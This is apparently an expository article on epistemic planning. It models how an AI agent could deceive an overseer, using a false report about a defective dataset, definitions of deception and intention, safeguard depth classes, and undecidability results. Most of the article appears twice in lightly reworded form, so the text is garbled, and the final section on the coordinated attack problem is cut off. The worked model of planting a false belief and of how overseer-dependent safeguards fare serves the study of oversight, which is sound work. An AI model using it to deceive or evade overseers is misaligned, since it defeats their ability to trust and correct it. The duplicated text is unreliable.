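# Formal limits on predicting deceptive plans by agents that reason about what others know

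## What an overseer would have to predict, and the logic used to describe it

Epistemic planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that deals with plans whose success depends on what somebody knows or believes. It combines methods from automated planning, which finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, with the language of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, which can express statements such as "she knows that he knows". Much of the work is about cooperation, e.g., robots that must decide whom to inform of what, but the same methods apply to an agent who wants somebody not to know something. In the standard example, a father has to collect and wrap a birthday present without his daughter finding out. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, writes the father's goal as a formula with four parts: the father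 is at home, he has the present, it is wrapped, and his daughter does not know that he has it. If she is at home, the only plan that works is to wrap the present at the post office.

Now suppose an overseer takes the daughter's place. An overseer is a person or system that watches an agent and must judge what it is doing or will do. The agent knows a fact that the overseer does not. It can reason about what the overseer knows and choose actions that keep the overseer ignorant of the fact or create a false belief about it. Whether anyone can predict such plans depends on what exactly they want to predict.

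### Four questions about a deceptive plan

Suppose an AI agent has prepared a defective dataset, and an overseer has to approve it before anyone uses it. This raises at least four questions, which are easy to confuse. (1) Does any deceptive plan exist, meaning a sequence of actions open to the agent that ends with the overseer believing the data are sound? This is the plan existence problem. (2) What will the overseer believe after a given plan, such as one in which the agent files a report, deletes a log and answers two of her queries? Working that out is belief tracking. (3) Does the agent have a strategy that works however the overseer reacts, whether she accepts the report, ignores it or orders an inspection? (4) Which plan will this particular agent choose?

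The answers constrain one another only loosely. An agent cannot choose a deceptive plan if none exists, but knowing that one exists does little to predict whether the agent will choose it. Any bookkeeper, for example, has ways of misleading an auditor, and many never use them. Tracking beliefs helps an overseer determine whether a deceptive plan exists, but only among plans up to a fixed length. With ten available actions there are 111,110 plans of at most five steps, and an overseer who can track beliefs could in principle check them all, but she would still know nothing about plans of six steps.

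Bolander distinguishes a plan, which is a fixed sequence of actions, from a strategy, or policy, which assigns an action to each situation that may arise. Two of his conditions on policies matter for deception. A policy must prescribe the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart, and it counts as a solution only if every possible execution reaches the goal. He also mentions weak policies, which may succeed but are not guaranteed to. His subject is uncertainty about outcomes rather than a hostile observer, but for the agent, an overseer's reaction is another outcome it does not control. An agent willing to risk failure needs only a weak policy, so a proof that no guaranteed strategy exists would give the overseer limited reassurance.

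An overseer can pose the questions about existence, belief and strategy using only a description of the available actions and of who observes what. Which plan the agent chooses also depends on information missing from that description: what the agent wants, how long it searches, and which of two equally good plans it prefers.

### Concealment, deception and intention

Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, report that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. Philosophers have proposed many definitions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, James Edwin Mahon takes the traditional definition of deceiving to be intentionally causing a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson requires only that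 the deceiver not believe it to be true. By his definition, Michael deceives Gertrude if he intentionally convinces her that an unsafe bridge is safe, even if he has no opinion on its condition. Carson's weaker condition suits AI systems, which can assert things without having a settled view of them. Deception here means intentionally causing the overseer to believe something false that the agent does not believe.

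Concealment is keeping the overseer from knowing a fact. Some philosophers would also call this deception. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan use the term "negative deception" for cases such as hiding a page of the newspaper so that another person does not read about an earthquake. Mahon sets out the reply that ignorance, such as having no idea what the capital of Estonia is, differs from error, such as believing that it is Riga. The distinction is worth keeping here whether or not concealment counts as deception, because ignorance and error have different logical forms.

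Deception does not require a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which was true in the present tense but invited a false conclusion about the past. It also mentions Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as if for a holiday in order to catch a thief. An overseer who checks each sentence of a report for truth can therefore still be deceived.

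The hard part of the definition is "intentionally". Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed a version for AI systems in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Starace and colleagues restate it, S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition although it is false, and S does not believe it. This account defines belief by behaviour. T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently on observing that it is false. Under this definition, an overseer who approves every dataset, whatever she hears, therefore has no identifiable belief about defects and cannot be deceived about them.

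Intention also has a behavioural test. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, put the basic version as follows. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Had the money been certain anyway, he would not have lit the fire, so he intended to collect it. Had the destruction of the car been certain anyway, he would have lit the fire all the same, so that was a side effect, even though he foresaw it. (Refinements cover agents with several reasons, none of which is sufficient alone, and outcomes that the agent intends only in some circumstances.)

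In the dataset example, the agent files a report stating that the data are sound. Under the test, it intended the overseer's false belief if it would have been willing to file an honest report, provided that she would still be convinced that nothing was wrong. If it filed the report because a template had already filled in that field and correcting it takes time, guaranteeing her belief would not change what it files, and the false belief is a side effect. The agent has deceived her only in the first case, though she is equally mistaken in both. The agent does not have to want the false belief for its own sake. Ward and colleagues count the necessary steps towards a goal as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to fetch coffee intends to resist, and an agent that needs the overseer to hold a false belief to get its data approved intends that belief.

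*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) describes a small game that illustrates all the conditions. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. A second player sees only that move, then chooses whether to attack, and wants to attack only a weak opponent. The signaller earns 2 for escaping attack and 1 for the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In the equilibrium the paper examines, the signaller always defends, and the second player attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller therefore earns 2 by defending and would earn only 1 by retreating honestly. If the second player held back whatever the signaller did, a weak signaller would earn 3 by retreating and still 2 by defending, so it would switch to retreating. Its reason for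 defending was therefore to prevent the attack. When a weak signaller defends, the second player holds back, just as it would if it had observed strength. It would have attacked if it had observed weakness, so it falsely believes that its opponent is strong.

The signaller here intends the other player's decision, as in the 2023 definition, not her belief. In this game the difference hardly matters, since the belief produces the decision. Taken literally, however, the three conditions also fit an agent that uses flattery to win approval from an overseer who already had the wrong idea about the data. The definition that requires the agent to cause the belief excludes this case and is safer to use.

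### Epistemic states and epistemic actions

Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which dates from the late 1990s, describes how actions change both the facts and what each agent knows or believes. The definitions below follow *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020), the main survey of what is and isn't computable about plans in this logic.

An epistemic state is a finite set of possible worlds, with one marked as actual. Each world has a list of the basic facts that hold in it, and each agent has links between worlds. A link from w to v means that if w were the actual world, the agent would consider v possible. An agent believes a statement at w if it is true in every world her links from w lead to. "Knows" is defined the same way, and which word is appropriate depends only on the pattern of links.

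An epistemic action has a parallel structure. It is a finite set of possible events, with one marked as the event that really happens and links showing which events each agent considers possible. Every event has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to occur. An event may also have a postcondition, which changes facts. For example, deleting a log makes "there is a log" false.

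The product update computes the new state from the old one. It forms all pairs of a world and an event, and keeps those in which the world satisfies the event's precondition. An agent has a link from one pair to another exactly when she has a link from the first world to the second and from the first event to the second. Facts carry over unless a postcondition changes them. The new actual world is the old actual world paired with the event that happened.

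The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of "knows" or "believes" operators nested inside one another. A plain statement of fact has depth 0, "O believes p" has depth 1, and "A believes that O believes p" has depth 2. A belief about someone's belief, as in the last example, is called a higher-order belief. Negating a formula doesn't change its depth, and a conjunction is as deep as its deeper part.

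### A false report, worked by hand

The defective dataset example can be modeled with two worlds, w1 and w2. The proposition d, that the data have a defect, is true in w1 and false in w2, so ¬d ("not d") holds in w2. The actual world is w1. Agent A can tell the worlds apart, so its links run from w1 to w1 and from w2 to w2. Overseer O cannot, so her links run from each world to both. At this stage O does not know d, and A knows that she does not.

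A now files a report stating that the data are sound. This could be either of two events. In e1, with precondition d, the data have a defect and the report is false. In e2, with precondition ¬d, the report is true. The actual event is e1. A knows which event is occurring, so its links run from each event to itself. O trusts the report, so her only link from either event leads to e2. Neither event has a postcondition, because filing a report does not alter the data.

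Two worlds and two events give four candidate pairs. The pair (w1, e2) is excluded because e2 requires ¬d and w1 has d. The pair (w2, e1) is excluded because e1 requires d and w2 has ¬d. This leaves (w1, e1), which is the actual world of the new state, and (w2, e2). O has a link from (w1, e1) to (w2, e2), since she had one from w1 to w2 and has one from e1 to e2. She has no link from (w1, e1) to itself because, although she had one from w1 to itself, she has none from e1 to itself. Her only link from (w2, e2) is to itself. A's links run from each pair to itself.

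Four statements hold in the actual world (w1, e1). First, d is true. Second, O believes ¬d, because the only world she considers possible is (w2, e2). Third, A believes that O believes ¬d, because A's only link from the actual world leads back to that same world, where O does believe ¬d. Fourth, O believes that A believes ¬d, so she takes the report to be sincere as well as correct.

*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) also models lying with a two-event action of the same shape, in which the listener's links lead only to the truthful event. Van Ditmarsch notes that he leaves out the intention behind a lie, and DEL in general has no symbol for it. In a planning problem, the goal formula partly makes up for this. If the formula includes "O believes ¬d" and the agent searches for a plan that makes it true, the search represents the intention. If O's false belief is a by-product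 of a plan with some other goal, the logic still represents the belief, but a test like that of Ward and colleagues is needed to tell whether the agent intended it.

The result of the calculation depends on O's trust. Suppose instead that she is suspicious and thinks A would file the same report either way, so her links run from each event to both events. The same two pairs survive, but O now has links from each of them to both, and she is exactly as uncertain as she was before the report. A has filed the same report with the same aim, but this time has achieved only concealment, not deception.

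In these examples A knows how O will take the report, but an agent may well not know this. Van Ditmarsch illustrates the point with a riddle in which Anne and Bill each hold a natural number, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne falsely says that she knows Bill's number. At the outset only a person holding 0 could know that, and Bill can work out that Anne has 2 or 4, so he catches the lie. If he had held 1, he would have believed her and concluded that she had 0. An outsider who sees both numbers can predict whether Bill will believe the lie, but Anne cannot, because she doesn't know whether he has 1 or 3.

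### What the example requires of the logic

After the false report, O has no link from the actual world to itself. Many models in epistemic logic rule this out by requiring each agent's links to form an equivalence relation, which gives every world a link to itself. That requirement makes false belief impossible, because if O has a link from the actual world to itself, she can believe a statement there only if it is true there. Bolander and colleagues give this as their reason for not restricting the links in general. Concealment is still possible under the requirement, since all links form equivalence relations before the report and O is already ignorant of d. A result proved only for equivalence relations can therefore apply to an agent that hides things, but not to one that plants a false belief.

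Whether hiding an event also misleads the overseer can depend on what she assumes. Bolander describes a private telephone call that a third person does not suspect. Nobody tells her anything false, yet she believes that no call took place, and Bolander has to give up equivalence relations to model this. If she had considered a secret call possible, she would only have been unsure whether one took place. An overseer who assumes that nothing happens out of her sight can therefore form false beliefs without receiving a false report.

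The second point is how complicated the example is. Bolander and colleagues sort planning tasks into classes T(m, n), where the preconditions of the events have modal depth at most m and the postconditions at most n, with n = −1 if there are no postconditions. *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots* (Bolander, 2023) gives some illustrations. An action with precondition "p and q" that makes p false and r true belongs to T(0, 0). An action that changes nothing and whose precondition is that one agent knows that another knows where a block lies belongs to T(2, −1). An action with precondition "agent 1 knows p" that gives p the truth value of "agent 2 knows q" belongs to T(1, 1).

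The false report has the preconditions d and ¬d and no postconditions, so it falls in T(0, −1), the simplest class. Deception therefore does not in itself require complicated actions. The report produces a belief about a belief, but this does not affect its class, which depends only on the actions and not on the depth of the goal.

How an action is written does matter, though. Van Ditmarsch's precondition for a lie from one agent to another is that the liar believes the opposite of what it says. Here that would be "A believes d", which has depth 1. In the example, A is right about d in both worlds, so d can replace "A believes d" and the task stays in T(0, −1). This substitution fails for an agent that may be mistaken about the data.

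An alarm has a similar effect. If O halts the release of the dataset only when she knows d, the event "O halts the release" has the precondition "O knows d", which has depth 1, so the task leaves T(0, −1). If everyone observes the halt and it changes no facts, the task lies in T(1, −1). If the halt also changes a fact, such as whether A still has access to the data, the task lies in T(1, 0). A rule that lets the release go ahead only while O does not know d has the same depth, because negation adds none. If O acts only on proof that A knew of the defect, the precondition is "O knows that A knows d", which has depth 2. A safeguard that depends on the overseer's own knowledge may thus move the planning problem into a harder class, but the particular task need not be hard, since the class also contains easy tasks.

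### When the overseer learns the truth

Plain DEL gives a bad result when O's false belief is corrected. Suppose that, after the false report, an inspector truthfully tells O that the data have a defect. The natural model is an action with a single event that has precondition d and that everyone observes. This action keeps the world (w1, e1), where d is true, and removes (w2, e2), where d is false. But (w2, e2) was the only world that O considered possible, so she now has no links from the actual world. Since an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible, O now believes every statement, including both d and ¬d.

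Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, illustrate this well-known flaw with Alice, who believes that she locked her office door and hears from Bob that it was open. She should change her mind, but the standard update leaves her with inconsistent beliefs. The problem arises only when an agent has a false belief. If O had merely been ignorant of d, she would have kept her link to the actual world and learned the truth from the inspector's message.

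This flaw affects automated searches for deceptive plans. The goal "d is true and O believes ¬d" is still vacuously true after the inspector's message, so a planner could return a "deception" that ends with the overseer hearing the truth. Adding "and O does not believe d" to the goal removes such plans, but it does not repair the model of what O thinks afterwards.

Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three ways a listener may treat a message that contradicts her beliefs: she accepts it and her beliefs become inconsistent, she rejects it, or she revises her beliefs to make them consistent again. A sensible overseer would often revise, so the logic needs additional structure, usually a plausibility order. O then believes what holds in the worlds she finds most plausible, but keeps the less plausible ones in case she needs them later. The false report moves the sound-data world to the top of her order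 without deleting the other world, and the inspection reverses the order. *Simplicial Semantics for Belief Revision* (2026) builds on the related idea of replacing a refuted world with a "nearby" one that fits the new information.

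## What an overseer would have to predict, and the logic used to describe it

Epistemic planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that deals with plans whose success depends on what somebody knows or believes. It draws on automated planning, which finds sequences of actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal, and on epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, which can express statements such as "she knows that he knows". Much of the work is about cooperation, e.g., robots that must decide whom to inform of what, but the same methods apply to an agent who wants somebody not to know something. In the standard example, a father has to collect and wrap a birthday present without his daughter finding out. Bolander (2017), in *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, writes his goal as a formula with four parts: the father is at home, he has the present, it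 is wrapped, and his daughter does not know that he has it. If she is at home, the only plan that works is to wrap the present at the post office.

Suppose the daughter is replaced by an overseer, a person or system that watches an agent and must judge what it is doing or will do. The agent knows a fact that the overseer does not, so there is a knowledge gap between them. The agent can reason about what the overseer knows and choose actions that maintain the gap or give the overseer a false belief. Whether anyone can predict such plans depends on what exactly they want to predict.

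### Four questions about a deceptive plan

Suppose an AI agent has prepared a defective dataset, and an overseer has to approve it before anyone uses it. This raises at least four questions that are easy to confuse. (1) Does any deceptive plan exist, meaning a sequence of actions available to the agent that ends with the overseer believing the data are sound? This is the plan existence problem. (2) What will the overseer believe after a given plan, such as one in which the agent files a report, deletes a log and answers two of her queries? Working this out is belief tracking. (3) Does the agent have a strategy that works however the overseer reacts, whether she accepts the report, ignores it or orders an inspection? (4) Which plan will this agent choose?

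The answers constrain one another only loosely. If no deceptive plan exists, the agent cannot choose one. If one does exist, the agent may still not choose it. Any bookkeeper has ways of misleading an auditor, but many never use them. Tracking beliefs helps an overseer determine whether a deceptive plan exists, but only among plans up to a given length. With ten available actions, there are 111,110 plans of at most five steps. An overseer who can track beliefs could in principle check all of them, but she still wouldn't know whether any six-step plan is deceptive.

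A plan is a fixed sequence of actions, while a strategy, which Bolander calls a policy, assigns an action to each situation that may arise. He sets two conditions that matter for deception: a policy must prescribe the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart, and it counts as a solution only if every possible execution reaches the goal. He also mentions weak policies, which can succeed but are not guaranteed to. Bolander writes about uncertain outcomes, not hostile observers, but to the agent an overseer's reaction is another outcome it does not control. An agent willing to risk failure needs only a weak policy, so a proof that no strategy is certain to succeed would only partly reassure the overseer.

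An overseer can pose the questions about existence, belief and strategy with only a description of the available actions and of who observes what. Which plan the agent chooses also depends on what it wants, how long it searches, and which of two equally good plans it prefers, and the description includes none of these.

### Concealment, deception and intention

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in an earlier review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition of deception. According to James Edwin Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional definition is that to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver not believe it to be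 true. On his definition, if Michael has no opinion on whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it is not, he has deceived her. Carson's condition suits AI systems, which can assert things without having any settled view of them. Deception here therefore means intentionally causing the overseer to believe something false that the agent does not itself believe.

Concealment is keeping the overseer from knowing a fact. Some philosophers count this as deception too. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan call it "negative deception", as when somebody hides a page of the newspaper to keep another person from reading about an earthquake. Mahon sets out the reply that ignorance and error are different states, since having no idea what the capital of Estonia is differs from believing that it is Riga. The distinction is worth keeping whether or not concealment counts as deception,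 because ignorance and error have different logical forms.

Deception does not require a false statement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry mentions Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship", which was in the present tense and invited a false conclusion about the past. It also mentions Kant's example of a man who packs a bag as though for a holiday in order to catch a thief. An overseer who checks each sentence of a report for truth can therefore still form a false belief that the agent meant her to have.

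The hard part of the definition is "intentionally". Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt proposed a version for AI systems in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). As Starace and colleagues restate it, S deceives T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T believes the proposition although it is false, and S does not believe it. In this account, T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would act differently on observing that it is false. An overseer who approves every dataset, whatever she learns, therefore has no identifiable belief about defects, so nobody can deceive her about them in this sense.

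Intention has a behavioural test as well, which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, put roughly as follows. An agent intended an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for it, had that other action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Had the money been certain anyway, he would not have lit the fire, so he intended to collect it. Had the destruction of the car been certain anyway, he would have lit the fire all the same, so that was a side effect, even though he foresaw it. (Refinements cover agents with several reasons, none of which is sufficient alone, and outcomes that the agent intends only in some circumstances.)

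In the dataset example, the agent reports that the data are sound. Under the test, it intended the overseer's false belief if it would have been content to report honestly, given a guarantee that she would be just as convinced that nothing was wrong. If it filed the report because a template had already filled in that field and correcting it takes time, it would have filed the same report even with the guarantee, and her false belief is a side effect. She is equally mistaken in both cases, but the agent has deceived her only in the first, because deception requires intent. Ward and colleagues count the necessary steps towards a goal as intended, even if the agent doesn't want them for their own sake. A robot that resists shutdown in order to fetch coffee therefore intends to resist, and an agent that needs a false belief in order to get its data approved intends that belief.

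A small game in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates all the conditions. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It sees its own type and then defends or retreats. A second player sees only that move, then attacks or holds back, and wants to attack only a weak opponent. The signaller earns 2 for escaping attack and 1 for the move that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In the equilibrium the paper examines, the signaller always defends, and the second player attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller thus earns 2 by defending but would earn only 1 by honestly retreating. If the second player's move were fixed at "no attack", the weak signaller would earn 3 by retreating and still 2 by defending, so it would retreat. Its reason for defending was therefore to prevent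 the attack. When the signaller is weak, the second player holds back just as it would if it had observed strength, and would have attacked if it had observed weakness, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

As in the 2023 definition, the signaller here intends the other player's decision, not their belief. The difference hardly matters in this game, since the belief produces the decision. Taken literally, however, the three conditions also fit an agent that uses flattery to win approval from an overseer who already had a false belief about the data. A definition that requires the agent to cause the false belief excludes this case and is safer to use.

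### Epistemic states and epistemic actions

Dynamic epistemic logic (DEL), which dates from the late 1990s, describes how actions change both the facts and what each agent knows or believes. The definitions below follow *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020), an overview of what is and isn't computable about plans in this logic.

An epistemic state is a finite set of possible worlds, one of which is marked as actual. Each world has a list of the basic facts that hold in it. Each agent has a set of links between worlds. A link from w to v means that if w were the actual world, the agent would consider v possible. An agent believes a statement at w if the statement is true in every world that the agent's links from w lead to. "Knows" is defined the same way, and which word is appropriate depends only on the pattern of links.

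An epistemic action is similarly a finite set of possible events, with one marked as the event that really happens and links showing which events each agent considers possible. Every event has a precondition, a formula that must be true for the event to occur. An event may also have a postcondition, which changes facts. For example, deleting a log makes "there is a log" false.

The product update computes the new state from the old one. It pairs every world with every event and keeps the pairs in which the world satisfies the event's precondition. An agent has a link from one pair to another exactly when she had a link from the first world to the second and has a link from the first event to the second. Facts carry over unless a postcondition changes them. The new actual world is the old actual world paired with the event that really happened.

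The modal depth of a formula is the largest number of "knows" or "believes" operators nested inside one another. A plain statement of fact has depth 0, "O believes p" has depth 1, and "A believes that O believes p" has depth 2. The last is a higher-order belief, which is a belief about someone's belief. Negating a formula does not change its depth, and a conjunction is as deep as its deeper part.

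### A false report, worked by hand

The defective dataset example has two possible worlds. The data have a defect (d) in w1, which is the actual world, and no defect (¬d, or "not d") in w2. Agent A can tell the worlds apart, so its links run from each world only to itself. Overseer O cannot, so her links run from each world to both. At this stage O does not know d, and A knows that she does not.

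A now reports that the data are sound. The report is false in event e1, which has precondition d (there is a defect), and true in event e2, which has precondition ¬d. The actual event is e1. A knows which event is occurring, so its links run from each event to itself. O trusts the report, so her links from both events lead only to e2. Neither event has a postcondition, because filing a report does not change the data.

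Two worlds and two events give four candidate pairs. The pair (w1, e2) drops out because e2 requires ¬d and w1 has d. The pair (w2, e1) drops out because e1 requires d and w2 has ¬d. This leaves (w1, e1), which is the actual world of the new state, and (w2, e2). O has a link from (w1, e1) to (w2, e2), since she had one from w1 to w2 and has one from e1 to e2. She has no link from (w1, e1) to itself because, although she had one from w1 to w1, she has none from e1 to e1. Her only link from (w2, e2) is to itself. A's links run from each pair to itself.

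In the actual world (w1, e1), the defect is present, so d is true. O believes ¬d, because the only world she considers possible is (w2, e2). A believes that O believes ¬d, because the only world A considers possible is the actual one, where O does believe it. O also believes that A believes ¬d, so she takes the report to be sincere as well as correct.

In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) models lying with a two-event action of the same shape as the one above, in which the listener's links lead only to the truthful event. He deliberately leaves out the intention behind a lie, and the version of DEL set out above has no symbol for it either. In a planning problem, the goal formula partly makes up for this. If the formula includes "O believes ¬d", the agent's search for a plan that makes it true represents the intention to deceive. If O's false belief is a by-product of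 a plan with some other goal, it will still appear in the model, but determining whether the agent intended it requires a test like that of Ward and colleagues.

The outcome of the calculation depends on O's trust. Suppose she suspects that A would file the same report either way, so her links run from each event to both events. The same two pairs survive, but O now has links from each pair to both, so she is as uncertain as she was before the report. A has filed the same report with the same aim, but this time has concealed the truth from O without deceiving her.

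In these examples A is right about how O takes the report, but an agent may well lack this knowledge. Van Ditmarsch uses a riddle in which Anne and Bill each hold a natural number, and both know that the numbers differ by one. Anne has 2 and Bill has 3. Anne says, falsely, that she knows Bill's number. At the outset only a person holding 0 could know that, and Bill can work out that Anne has 2 or 4, so he catches the lie. If he had held 1, he would have believed her and concluded that she had 0. Anne cannot tell whether Bill has 1 or 3, so she cannot predict whether he will believe her, though an outsider who sees both numbers can.

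### Links, depth and the overseer's alarm

After the false report, O has no link from the actual world to itself. Many models in epistemic logic rule this out by requiring each agent's links to form an equivalence relation, which gives every world a link to itself. With such a link, O could believe a statement in the actual world only if it were true there, so the requirement makes false belief impossible. Bolander and colleagues give this as the reason for not restricting the links in general. Concealment is still possible under the requirement, since all links form equivalence relations before the report and O is ignorant of d. A result proved only for equivalence relations can therefore apply to an agent that hides things, but not to one that plants a false belief.

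Whether hiding an event also misleads an overseer can depend on what she assumes. Bolander describes a private telephone call that a third person doesn't suspect. Nobody tells her anything false, yet she believes that no call took place, and Bolander has to give up equivalence relations to model this. If she had considered a secret call possible, she would only have been unsure whether one took place. An overseer who assumes that nothing happens out of her sight can therefore form false beliefs without receiving a false report.

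The false report is as simple as an action can be by one common measure, modal depth. Bolander and colleagues sort planning tasks into classes T(m, n), where the preconditions of the events have modal depth at most m and the postconditions at most n. They write n = −1 if there are no postconditions. *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots* (Bolander 2023) gives examples. An action with precondition "p and q" that makes p false and r true belongs to T(0, 0). An action that changes nothing, and whose precondition is that one agent knows that another knows where a block is, belongs to T(2, −1). An action with precondition "agent 1 knows p" that gives p the truth value of "agent 2 knows q" belongs to T(1, 1).

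The false report has the preconditions d and ¬d and no postconditions, so it falls in T(0, −1), the lowest class. The classes measure only the actions, not the depth of the goal. Deception as such therefore does not require complicated actions, even when, as here, it produces a belief about a belief.

How an action is written does matter, though. Van Ditmarsch's precondition for one agent lying to another is that the liar believes the opposite of what it says. Here that would be "A believes d", which has depth 1. In the example, A is right about d in both worlds, so the plain fact d can replace A's belief and the task stays in T(0, −1). The substitution fails for an agent that may itself be mistaken about the data.

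An alarm has a similar effect. Suppose O halts the release of the dataset only if she knows d. The event "O halts the release" then has the precondition "O knows d", which has depth 1, so the task leaves T(0, −1). If everyone observes the halt but it changes no facts, the task lies in T(1, −1). If the halt also changes a fact, such as whether A still has access to the data, the task lies in T(1, 0). The depth is still 1 if the release instead goes ahead only while O does not know d, because negation adds no depth. If O acts only on proof that A was aware of the defect, the precondition is "O knows that A knows d", which has depth 2. A safeguard that depends on the overseer's knowledge may therefore move the planning problem into a harder class, but the particular task may still be easy, since harder classes also contain easy tasks.

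### When the overseer learns the truth

Plain DEL works badly if, after the false report, an inspector truthfully tells O that the data have a defect. The natural model is an action with a single event that has precondition d and that everyone observes. The world (w1, e1) satisfies d and remains, but (w2, e2), the only world O considered possible, does not satisfy d and is removed. O now has no links from the actual world. Since an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible, O believes every statement, including both d and ¬d.

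The flaw is well known. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Belardinelli and Zhang, 2026) illustrates it with Alice, who believes that she locked her office door and hears from Bob that it was open. She should change her mind, but the standard update leaves her with inconsistent beliefs. The problem arises only when the agent holds a false belief. If O had merely been ignorant of d, she would have kept her link to the actual world and learned the truth from the inspector's message.

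The flaw also affects automated searches for deceptive plans. The goal "d is true and O believes ¬d" is still vacuously true after the inspector's message, so a planner could return a "deception" that ends with the overseer hearing the truth. Adding "and O does not believe d" to the goal removes such plans, but it does not repair the model of what O thinks afterwards.

Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three ways in which a listener may treat a message that contradicts her beliefs: she accepts it and her beliefs become inconsistent, she rejects it, or she revises her beliefs so that they are consistent again. A sensible overseer would often revise, which requires adding structure to the logic, usually a plausibility order. O then believes what holds in the worlds she finds most plausible, without discarding the others. The false report moves the sound-data world to the top of her order, and the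 inspection reverses the order. *Simplicial Semantics for Belief Revision* (2026) uses a related idea, replacing a refuted world with a "nearby" one that fits the new information.

Belardinelli and Zhang prove that plausibility orders cannot represent a hedged message, e.g., that the data *might* have a defect, which makes O suspend judgement without giving her any new belief about the data. Inspectors often have nothing firmer to offer, so this is a gap for a theory of oversight. Belardinelli and Zhang instead keep ordinary links and add an operation that restores the excluded possibilities. However, the results on plan existence mostly concern plain DEL, and they are a better guide to how an agent can cause a false belief than to what happens after someone corrects it.

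### Decidability and the cost of an answer

Those results use terms from computability and complexity theory. A decision problem is a yes-or-no question asked of every member of a class, such as whether a planning task has a solution, asked of every task in T(1, 0). It is decidable if some algorithm gives the right answer for every instance, and undecidable otherwise. It is semi-decidable if some algorithm confirms every "yes" in finite time but may run forever when the answer is "no".

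Plan existence in DEL is at least semi-decidable, and the worked example indicates why. A computer can check any given plan by carrying out its product updates in order and then testing the goal. It can check all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on, stopping at the first that works. This search will find a plan if one exists, but otherwise it will never stop. Ordinary planning with n basic facts has at most 2ⁿ states, so a search eventually runs out of new ones and can stop. Epistemic states built from the same facts can keep growing, and plan existence in DEL is undecidable in general.

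Proofs of such results usually work by reduction. A reduction from problem B to problem C is a computable rule that turns every instance of B into an instance of C with the same answer. Any algorithm for C then gives an algorithm for B, so if B is undecidable, C is too.

Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of decidable problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, although finding the proof may take much longer. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation runs, and EXPTIME contains those solvable in exponential time. Each class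 includes the one before it. P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, but it is still unknown whether P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it in polynomial time, so it is as hard as any problem in the class. Plan existence for T(0, −1), the class of the false report, is PSPACE-complete.

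## Proofs that no general method can rule out a plan

An algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists for a task in the class that contains the false report, although it may take a very long time. A series of proofs between 2011 and 2026 established that no algorithm can do this for every task once actions may depend on what somebody knows. An overseer therefore has no general method for ruling out a deceptive plan in this wider class. All of the proofs rely on the fact that epistemic states can grow.

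### How a state grows

The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals, a and b, are in separate camps and will win only if they attack at the same time. General a has decided to attack at dawn and wants b to know. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger on the way.

Bolander and colleagues start with two worlds, w1 and w2. The fact d, that general a will attack at dawn, is true in w1 and false in w2, and w1 is the actual world. General a can tell these worlds apart, but general b cannot. Sending the messenger is an action with two possible events. In e1 the messenger reaches b, with the precondition that d is true and the messenger starts with a. In e2 the enemy captures the messenger, which can happen in any world. General b can tell the two events apart, but a cannot because he does not see what happens on the road.

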